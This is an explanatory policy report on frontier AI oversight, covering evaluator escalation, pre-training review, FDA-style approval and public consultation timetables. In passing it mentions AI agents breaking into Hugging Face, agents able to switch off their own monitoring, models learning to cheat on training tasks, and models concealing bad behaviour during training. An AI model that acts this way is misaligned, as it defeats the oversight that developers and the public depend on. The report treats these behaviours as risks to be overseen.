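The decision is evidence that a developer won't always release a model it has paid to train. It also suggests that employees are the people most able to stop a launch, because they see the model first and can speak to the executives responsible. Outsiders may still have had some influence, since the heavy scrutiny of OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face may have made its executives more cautious. But the company could reverse its decision at any time, and the public can't tell whether it would have released an equally unreliable model under less scrutiny.

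### Escalation and the duty to respond

An evaluator who finds a serious problem needs a way to reach someone with the power to act on it. For example, an evaluator might find that a company's agents can switch off their own monitoring, and the team responsible might say it will deal with this after the next launch. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for such cases.

Without a formal procedure, the evaluator has no other recourse. This appears to have been the case in METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic, but it didn't matter because the company fixed problems quickly.

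A rule could instead require the evaluator to report the problem to a named executive, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. This prevents the team from keeping the finding to itself. But the executive may also want the launch to go ahead, or may lack the authority to stop it.

A board or another oversight body has more authority. Charnock and colleagues mention two such bodies. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, helps to choose its directors. Such bodies don't always use their powers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

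In the most serious cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body, which might be able to investigate or order repairs. But Charnock and colleagues think this will be difficult to arrange while embedded assessments are voluntary, because a developer that expects evaluators to report it to the government may stop inviting them. They recommend starting with reports to the executive and the board, and adding the government later.

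They don't specify exactly which findings should trigger each step, and the parties could easily argue about that during a crisis. One simple rule would be to send a finding to the board if the evaluator has called it serious and the company hasn't fixed it by an agreed date. Even this rule requires the evaluator to know whether the company has fixed the problem, which is difficult for someone who is no longer on site.

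Charnock and colleagues also want developers to respond publicly to each report. A developer would publish the recommendations it intends to adopt, a plan and timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for declining any others. It would then report on its progress. OpenAI did part of this in its published response to the gpt-oss reviewers, which suggests the idea is practical.

This duty resembles the European requirement that an authority explain how it dealt with public comments, but it is weaker in three ways. It covers only the evaluator's recommendations, so a hospital or a member of the public would get no answer. The answer would come from the developer, which wants to release the model, rather than from an authority judging between the developer and its critics. In Europe, someone who receives a poor answer can ask a court to examine the decision, while a reader of the developer's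 response could only complain. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would improve on this somewhat by giving the government an opinion on whether the developer's response was adequate.

A duty to respond also doesn't stop the developer from acting first. The developer could launch a model on Monday and wait until Friday to publish its reasons for rejecting the evaluator's advice. Any such duty would need a rule, like the one for European authorities, that the response must come no later than the decision.

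### Review before training

A model can do harm before its release, so a review may need to start before training. Such a review is difficult because the model doesn't exist yet.

The developer could still submit a good deal of information. It knows roughly how much computing power it will use, and can forecast the model's abilities from those of earlier models. It could describe the training data, including any dangerous biology data it has removed, and the tasks the model will practise on. It could also explain how it will protect the weights, where the agents will run, who will monitor them and what result would make it stop.

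An outsider could judge some of this quite well. A security specialist can use an existing model to try to break out of the environment where the agents will run, before the company puts a stronger one in it. Charnock and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of the training tasks to see whether a model could cheat at them, since a task that rewards cheating may teach a model to cheat elsewhere. A reviewer can also check whether the conditions for stopping are clear enough to tell when the model has met them.

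Before training, a model's abilities are hard to forecast, and its character is harder still. Nobody can say with confidence whether it will deceive its developers. A review at this point can therefore approve the training plan and its precautions, but not the model.

For that reason the review would have to continue during the training run. Evaluators could test saved copies of the model and look for bad behaviour that rises and then suddenly falls, a possible sign of concealment. Charnock and colleagues think this need not delay the developer, because the tests can run alongside the training. In an early pilot, the evaluators could write the tests and let the developer run them, so that the copies never leave the company. This would be cheap and secure, but the evaluators would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

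Drug trials are a precedent for approving an experiment before anyone knows the result. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. The company can start after 30 days unless the FDA orders it to wait. The FDA decides whether the company has taken enough care in how it will find out whether the drug works. A government could treat a large training run in the same way, which would be close to the last stage of Belfield's proposal.

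*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 specialists on 27 ways of reducing those risks. Outside audits and risk assessments before deployment were among the three most popular measures, but the survey also recorded a concern about "assessment-washing", in which a company uses an assessment to look responsible without changing what it does. The danger is probably greatest before training, when the developer can offer a well-written plan and there are no test results to check it against. Publishing the conditions for stopping would help, because anyone could later compare them with what the company did.

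### Approval by a public authority

A government could go further and forbid developers to release a frontier model, or even train one, without permission. Drug licensing is the usual example. A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it convinces the FDA that the medicine is safe and effective for its intended use.

The best argument for approval is that it gives developers a strong reason to produce good evidence, while the present system lets them benefit from not knowing. METR found in May that Anthropic's report did not support its own conclusion, and the model stayed on sale. A drug company whose application didn't support its conclusion would have to do more work before it could sell the drug. Approval also solves the problem of access, since an authority can refuse to consider an application until it has seen what it needs.

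Requiring approval would also protect careful developers. A company that postpones a launch today may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and that risk would be smaller if every company had to pass the same review. It would also give the decision to someone who doesn't earn money from the release, which no arrangement for paying or embedding evaluators can do.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) object in *An FDA for AI?* that even defining the product is hard. A drug is a fixed substance that doctors give to particular patients for a particular illness, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses, its developer keeps changing it, and other companies build on it. The paper also argues that the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to estimate their likelihood well. A regulator would have no equivalent of a clinical trial that measures how many patients recover.

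An authority with poor tests might approve a dangerous model and reassure everyone, or block a safe one that would have helped people. The second mistake is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a delayed model would have helped. The FDA usually takes eight months to a year to review a new drug. An AI model that waited that long might be obsolete before anyone could use it.

The authority would also need many more experts than the American testing institute can afford. Without them, it would depend on developers to explain their own models. The government could partly answer this objection by charging applicants for approval, as the FDA does, and using the fees to pay for experts, though it might still not find enough of them.

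Some critics worry more about political control. An administration could delay the model of a company that had annoyed it, or approve a friend's. Outside experts wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since even the FDA can overrule its advisers. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although almost no one on its advisory committee had accepted that the evidence showed a benefit. Three members then resigned. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make abuse harder but wouldn't rule it out.

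Others fear that a government would have too little power. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that a draft bill from Anthropic would set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model, while stopping states from blocking models themselves. An approval system reverses the burden of proof, because the authority can refuse a model without first proving that it is dangerous.

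A short compulsory delay is a possible compromise. If a qualified evaluator advised against a release, the developer would have to wait, say, 30 days while an authority looked at the evidence and the evaluator retested the model. The value of the delay depends on its cost and the chance that the extra time reveals something. If a month's delay costs society $500 million and a serious fault would cause $50 billion of harm, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that harm. Gottheimer's bill has a similar provision for weapons and cyberattacks, but its review would happen whether or not an evaluator objected.

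In the case of Claude Opus 4, such a rule would have required Anthropic to let Apollo test the final version. If that version had behaved well, the company might have lost a few weeks, but its rivals would have gained from the delay. An evaluator who knows that one sentence can cost a client hundreds of millions of dollars may also hesitate to write it. The rule would work only if developers couldn't choose or dismiss these evaluators.

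## Arguments for and against public consultation on frontier models

A public authority with the power to block a model could still decide without consulting anyone the model might harm. No law yet requires public consultation on a particular frontier model, but some ratings of AI safety practice now include it as a criterion. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which is linked to the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reserves its top tier for cases where the public can take part and gets responses to its comments. A much lower tier requires only public education about risks.

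### The case for consultation

Supporters of public consultation argue from four premises that people other than the developer and its chosen evaluators should be able to comment before the developer releases a frontier model, or before anyone settles the rules for releasing it.

1. People who bear a risk have a claim to be heard before someone else accepts it for them.

*AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business, 2026) says companies should talk about "rights-holders" instead of "stakeholders", meaning people whose lives AI materially affects, often without their knowledge or consent. A company that can choose which stakeholders to invite to a meeting still has no say over who has rights.

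A critic can reply that people routinely bear risks from new products without being consulted. Carmakers don't consult pedestrians before launching a new model, but pedestrians help elect the government that sets safety rules for cars. This reply works only where a government sets the rules. The developer of a frontier model mostly decides how much risk is acceptable, and the public doesn't elect the developer. Consultation is also a modest demand, since being heard is much less than having a veto.

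2. How much risk is acceptable is a value judgment, not only a technical question.

In nuclear power, for example, American operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, while the French threshold is 1 in 100,000, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. French and American engineers know the same physics, so much of the tenfold difference presumably comes from how cautious each country wants to be. In both countries, a public agency made that choice.

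*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. If the damage is $500 million and the limit is one percentage point a year, the threshold allows up to $5 million a year in expected extra losses. A security specialist may be able to estimate whether a model stays within that limit, but the estimate doesn't show whether a better coding assistant is worth an expected $5 million a year in losses to other people. The paper argues that AI companies already make such trade-offs implicitly.

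At the AI Action Summit, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together experts from AI companies, aviation and nuclear power. The OECD's account of the meeting, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reports that the experts considered thresholds "laden with value judgements" and warned that putting a threshold into numbers can hide this.

A risk threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The experts agreed fairly strongly (1.23) that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. They were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically rule out a release. If nobody can tell whether a model's risk is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million,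 a public debate about which is tolerable may not settle much.

But bad estimates make the value judgment more important. When a developer can't show whether its model is dangerous, somebody has to decide whether to release it anyway or wait, and people without training in statistics can have a sensible opinion about that.

3. Outsiders know things that evaluators don't.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the expertise needed to prevent harm often lies outside the companies that build models. It cites work by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that corporate routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants a company to notice. For example, developers trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but this training became less effective when some users had very long conversations.

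The users in this example, however, discovered the problem by using the product. Nobody outside the company has used an unreleased model, so a critic could say that developers should collect complaints after the launch instead of comments before it. This objection is fair for flaws specific to the new model, but weaker for knowledge about the settings in which people will use it. For example, a nurse may know that night staff paste patients' notes into the current model without having tried the next one.

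4. Open comment disciplines a paid assessor.

Assessors who expect public criticism of their reports have a reason to check them more carefully, and developers have less to gain from hiring lenient assessors. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues were very worried about bias. The statement they agreed with second most strongly (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds.

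The Gujarat experiment offers only limited support for public consultation. Its auditors knew that someone might measure the same chimney again, whereas a commenter usually has only the report. An assessor might also respond to critics by making the report longer rather than more honest. Still, any careful reader can see some faults in a report, such as a survey that was too small or an evaluator who had only four days. Open comment can catch weak reasoning, but it can't replace a second team with access to the model.

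The premise about value judgments seems the most secure of the four. It supports consulting the public on how much risk to accept, but not on whether a test of hacking ability was technically sound.

### The case against

Opponents conclude that expert review should come without open comment, at least for now. They have five main premises.

1. Lay commenters lack expertise.

The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study thought thresholds should draw on input from academic and research institutions (1.43) and from the people most affected (1.04), but they were less enthusiastic about input from the general public (0.66). Some warned that members of the public, including those most at risk, often don't know enough about the technology to give useful input.

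An open consultation doesn't attract a random sample of the public. The OECD also ran a public consultation on thresholds, and its 45 participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers. At least three participants had also taken part in the expert survey. The comments were therefore probably well informed, but it is hard to treat them as the views of the general public.

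2. The decisive evidence is hazardous or secret.

Commenters can't judge whether a model would help someone make a virus if the model's answers are too dangerous to publish. METR's November review of Anthropic shows how much of the evidence a company may also remove for commercial reasons. This is a nearly decisive objection to public comment on test results, but a weak one to comment on which harms to test for, how much risk to accept and what should happen after a failure, because people can discuss those subjects without seeing dangerous instructions.

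3. Review is slower than releases.

If a comment period lasts longer than a model stays current, people will be commenting on a product that its developer is about to replace. Whether this would happen depends on what they are commenting on and when the period starts, as the timetable in the next part shows.

4. Organised interests dominate.

A developer can pay lawyers to write a 200-page submission, which a patients' group with one volunteer may be unable to match. IHRB reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep information about the energy and water use of individual data centres from affected communities, researchers and journalists. Campaign groups can also overwhelm a consultation with form letters, as they did when the White House withdrew its environmental rules.

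But without a consultation, organised interests still meet officials in private, where nobody else can answer them. A consultation that publishes every submission at least lets a rival or a journalist check what a company told the government. It doesn't give the patients' group more volunteers, so an authority that wanted to hear from the group would have to pay for help or ask it directly.

5. No public authority is obliged to listen.

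A developer that consults the public about its own model can ignore the comments it receives. IHRB found the same problem with data centres, where neighbours often say that companies consult them but they rarely feel heard. It argues that engagement should be judged by whether it "shifts outcomes". Government consultations can also fail this test. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares formal consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns.

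This is the most serious objection in the United States, where no agency has a general power over releases. A company could even use a consultation to deflect criticism, by telling critics that they had their chance to comment. A legislature can remove the objection by requiring an authority to make the decision and explain it. Until then, a developer could partly address the objection by promising to publish its responses to comments before it decides.

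### A timetable with numbers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 between 22 May 2025 and 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days apart. OpenAI's pace in 2026 looks at least as fast, since METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and OpenAI had already planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, with the original Astra in between.

The table shows the total number of days from when a model is ready for its final tests to its release. Evaluators now often get up to 14 days. A fuller test takes 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. The comment periods are the European minimum of 30 days and the old American minimum of 45. The time for preparing a report and answering comments is an assumption and is probably too short.

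| Step | No consultation | Comment on results, 30 days | Comment on results, 45 days, with fuller tests | Comment on the test plan during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final tests | 14 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| Preparing a public report | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Comment period | 0 | 30 | 45 | 0 (already over) |
| Answering comments | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Total days before release | 14 | 65 | 94 | 21 |

A 30-day comment period on the results fits between two releases with three weeks to spare. If the comments persuade the developer to change a safeguard and the evaluators need another 14 days to retest it, the total rises to 79 days, plus the time to make the change. The longer version takes 94 days, so the next model would be ready before the authority had finished with this one.

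Reviews can overlap, so if each model waited equally long, the developer could still release a new one every 86 days rather than every 94. Each model would arrive later than it does now, by 51 days with the shorter comment period and 80 days with the longer. The delay would mainly harm customers, who would have to use an older and perhaps less safe model in the meantime, and the developer, if its rivals didn't have to wait. A rule that covered every large developer would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

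Delaying a model's release for public comment would do little to prevent harm inside the company, because staff may already be using the model.

Public comment on the test plan would fit the development schedule much better than comment on the test results. A training run takes months, so the developer could publish the plan near the start, take comments for 30 days and give the evaluators a list of extra things to test. A hospital, for example, could ask for a test against software that nobody can update. The tests would still end on time, and the release would come only a week later than it does now. However, the public could not comment on what the tests found.

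Neither a lawsuit nor a slow consultation fits any of these schedules. The OECD's consultation was open for 67 days, until 1 October 2024, and Schuett and colleagues published the results in August 2025. Anthropic released two new versions of Opus in that time. An authority could be quicker, since the OECD was doing research and had no deadline, but it would need dedicated staff to read comments.

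### Consulting on thresholds and safety frameworks

The easiest way to save time is to consult on rules that apply to many models. Environmental law already does this through strategic environmental assessment. Under a 2001 EU directive, an authority that prepares certain plans or programmes, such as a regional plan for wind farms, must report on their likely environmental effects and on reasonable alternatives. The public can comment on the draft plan and the report together. The authority must take the comments into account before adopting the plan, then publish a statement explaining how it did so.

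A wind farm built under the plan may still need its own environmental impact assessment. But the authority doesn't have to reconsider whether the region should have wind farms, so the later consultation can focus on the site.

In AI, the equivalent of the plan would be a safety framework or a government threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, a manageable number. Google DeepMind says it will update its framework at least once a year. A 45-day comment period and 30 days for answers would take up 75 days of that year. At Anthropic's former pace, a developer would release about four models under the resulting framework without a separate consultation on each.

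Several groups have proposed forms of public consultation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) would have an outside party set the acceptable level of risk after a public debate and before anyone certifies a system, and would let affected people contest it. It compares this with IEC 61508, an engineering standard for safety equipment that requires the level of safety to be set before design begins. Most of the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people to set thresholds (1.08). They strongly rejected leaving the decision to companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

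Current practice is far from public consultation on acceptable risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories to the EU code are to set and justify their own risk thresholds, so developers still decide how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a criterion for whether a developer consults the public or asks regulators about acceptable risk. It gave Google DeepMind's framework 10% on this criterion, having found no evidence that the company had asked the public how much risk they would accept.

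A consultation on frameworks would have to overcome what German planners call the participation paradox. People tend to ignore a plan while it is abstract and become interested when construction begins, after the authority has made the important choices. The OECD's consultation on AI thresholds had only 45 participants, which suggests that it had the same problem.

The frameworks are also hard to comment on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by how likely it is to cause a given harm. Few people can say whether a model's score on a biology test is acceptable. People could say more about a scenario, such as a model that makes a successful attack on a water company twice as likely. But someone would have to translate the scores into scenarios, and the choice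 of scenarios would influence the answers.

Finally, a developer can change its framework after the consultation. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them. A new comment period whenever a developer plans to weaken its framework would make this harder to do quietly.

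Nobody seems to have tested whether a consultation can produce a threshold that a developer follows. Ziosi and colleagues list turning public participation into concrete action in risk management as an open problem.

### Randomly selected citizen panels

A citizen panel avoids relying on whoever chooses to write in. The organisers invite a random sample of the population and choose members by lottery from those who accept. The panel hears evidence, discusses it and makes joint recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made such panels a permanent part of government, and proposes them for decisions about personal data, where individuals now click "accept" on terms they haven't read.

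A panel would suit the question of how much risk is acceptable, because its members have time to learn and no product to sell. A company can't pack it with supporters, and no one can outvote its members by sending in 10,000 letters written by a chatbot.

Most people invited to join a public panel decline. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts the usual acceptance rate at 8 to 13%. If the organisers sent 10,000 invitations, they could expect 800 to 1,300 volunteers, enough to choose 100 members who match the population in age, sex and income. They couldn't easily correct for interest in AI, which might be much higher among the people who accepted. The organisers also choose the speakers, so a developer that supplied most of the experts could influence the panel without choosing any of its members.

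The same paper discusses AI tools that would help far more people think through a question on their own, and the risk that people would rely on them too much. In a consultation on frontier models, a tool that ran on a model made by one of the companies under review would create a conflict of interest.

Panels need weeks or months, so they could advise on a threshold once a year but not on each release. In early 2024, Belgium held a panel on AI policy in general, in which 60 randomly selected people met over three weekends. No panel appears to have set a risk threshold for a frontier model, and it's uncertain whether two panels given the same evidence would choose similar thresholds. An organiser could test this by running two panels at once.

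### Security-cleared public advocates

Neither an open consultation nor a citizen panel can deal with secret evidence, but courts have a partial solution. In some British national security cases, a special advocate with security clearance sees evidence that the government withholds from a person and argues on that person's behalf. The American court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint a cleared outsider to argue for privacy and civil liberties.

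An advocate in an AI review could start by collecting concerns from hospitals, unions and members of the public. She would then read the unredacted report, question the evaluators and argue, for example, that the tests ignored hospitals' old software. A second evaluator would give a neutral opinion, but the advocate would look for the best case against the release, which is nobody's job in a commissioned assessment.

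In the British system, an advocate who has seen the secret evidence generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents without permission. Special advocates have complained about this restriction. Under the same rule, an AI advocate couldn't tell the hospital what the company's explanation was, although the hospital might be able to tell her it was nonsense. She could reduce the problem by asking as many questions as possible before opening the report.

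In court, an advocate argues before a judge, but in most AI reviews she would be arguing before the developer. The proposal therefore depends on an authority that can at least delay a release. It also seems to lack a detailed published plan for frontier models, so basic questions such as who would appoint and pay the advocates are still open.

### Comment on a redacted report

A cheaper option is to publish the assessment without its dangerous and secret passages and let anyone comment on the rest. British nuclear regulators do something similar when they assess a new reactor design before anyone has a site for it. The company publishes its safety documents online, leaving out sensitive material, and answers comments from the public. The regulators can see the comments and answers and read the full documents.

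When the public can read only a redacted report, a regulator needs the full version. Commenters who see only part of the argument will sometimes object to a gap that the redacted passages fill. A regulator with the full report can dismiss those objections and pursue the others. If only the developer has the full version, it can claim that the redacted passages answer every objection, and nobody else can check.

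Legislators could easily add a comment period to the redacted reports that Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act cover, because these reports follow their own schedule and don't hold up a release. Allowing 30 days for comments and 14 for answers would leave more than four months of the FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle, and the verifier could investigate the best objections in its next review. The comments would usually come too late for models already on sale, but they could affect how the company monitors those models.

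No developer or government seems to have tried this with a frontier model. A trial could start by inviting comments on an existing report, then count how many identified a real flaw that the evaluator had missed despite having the full evidence.
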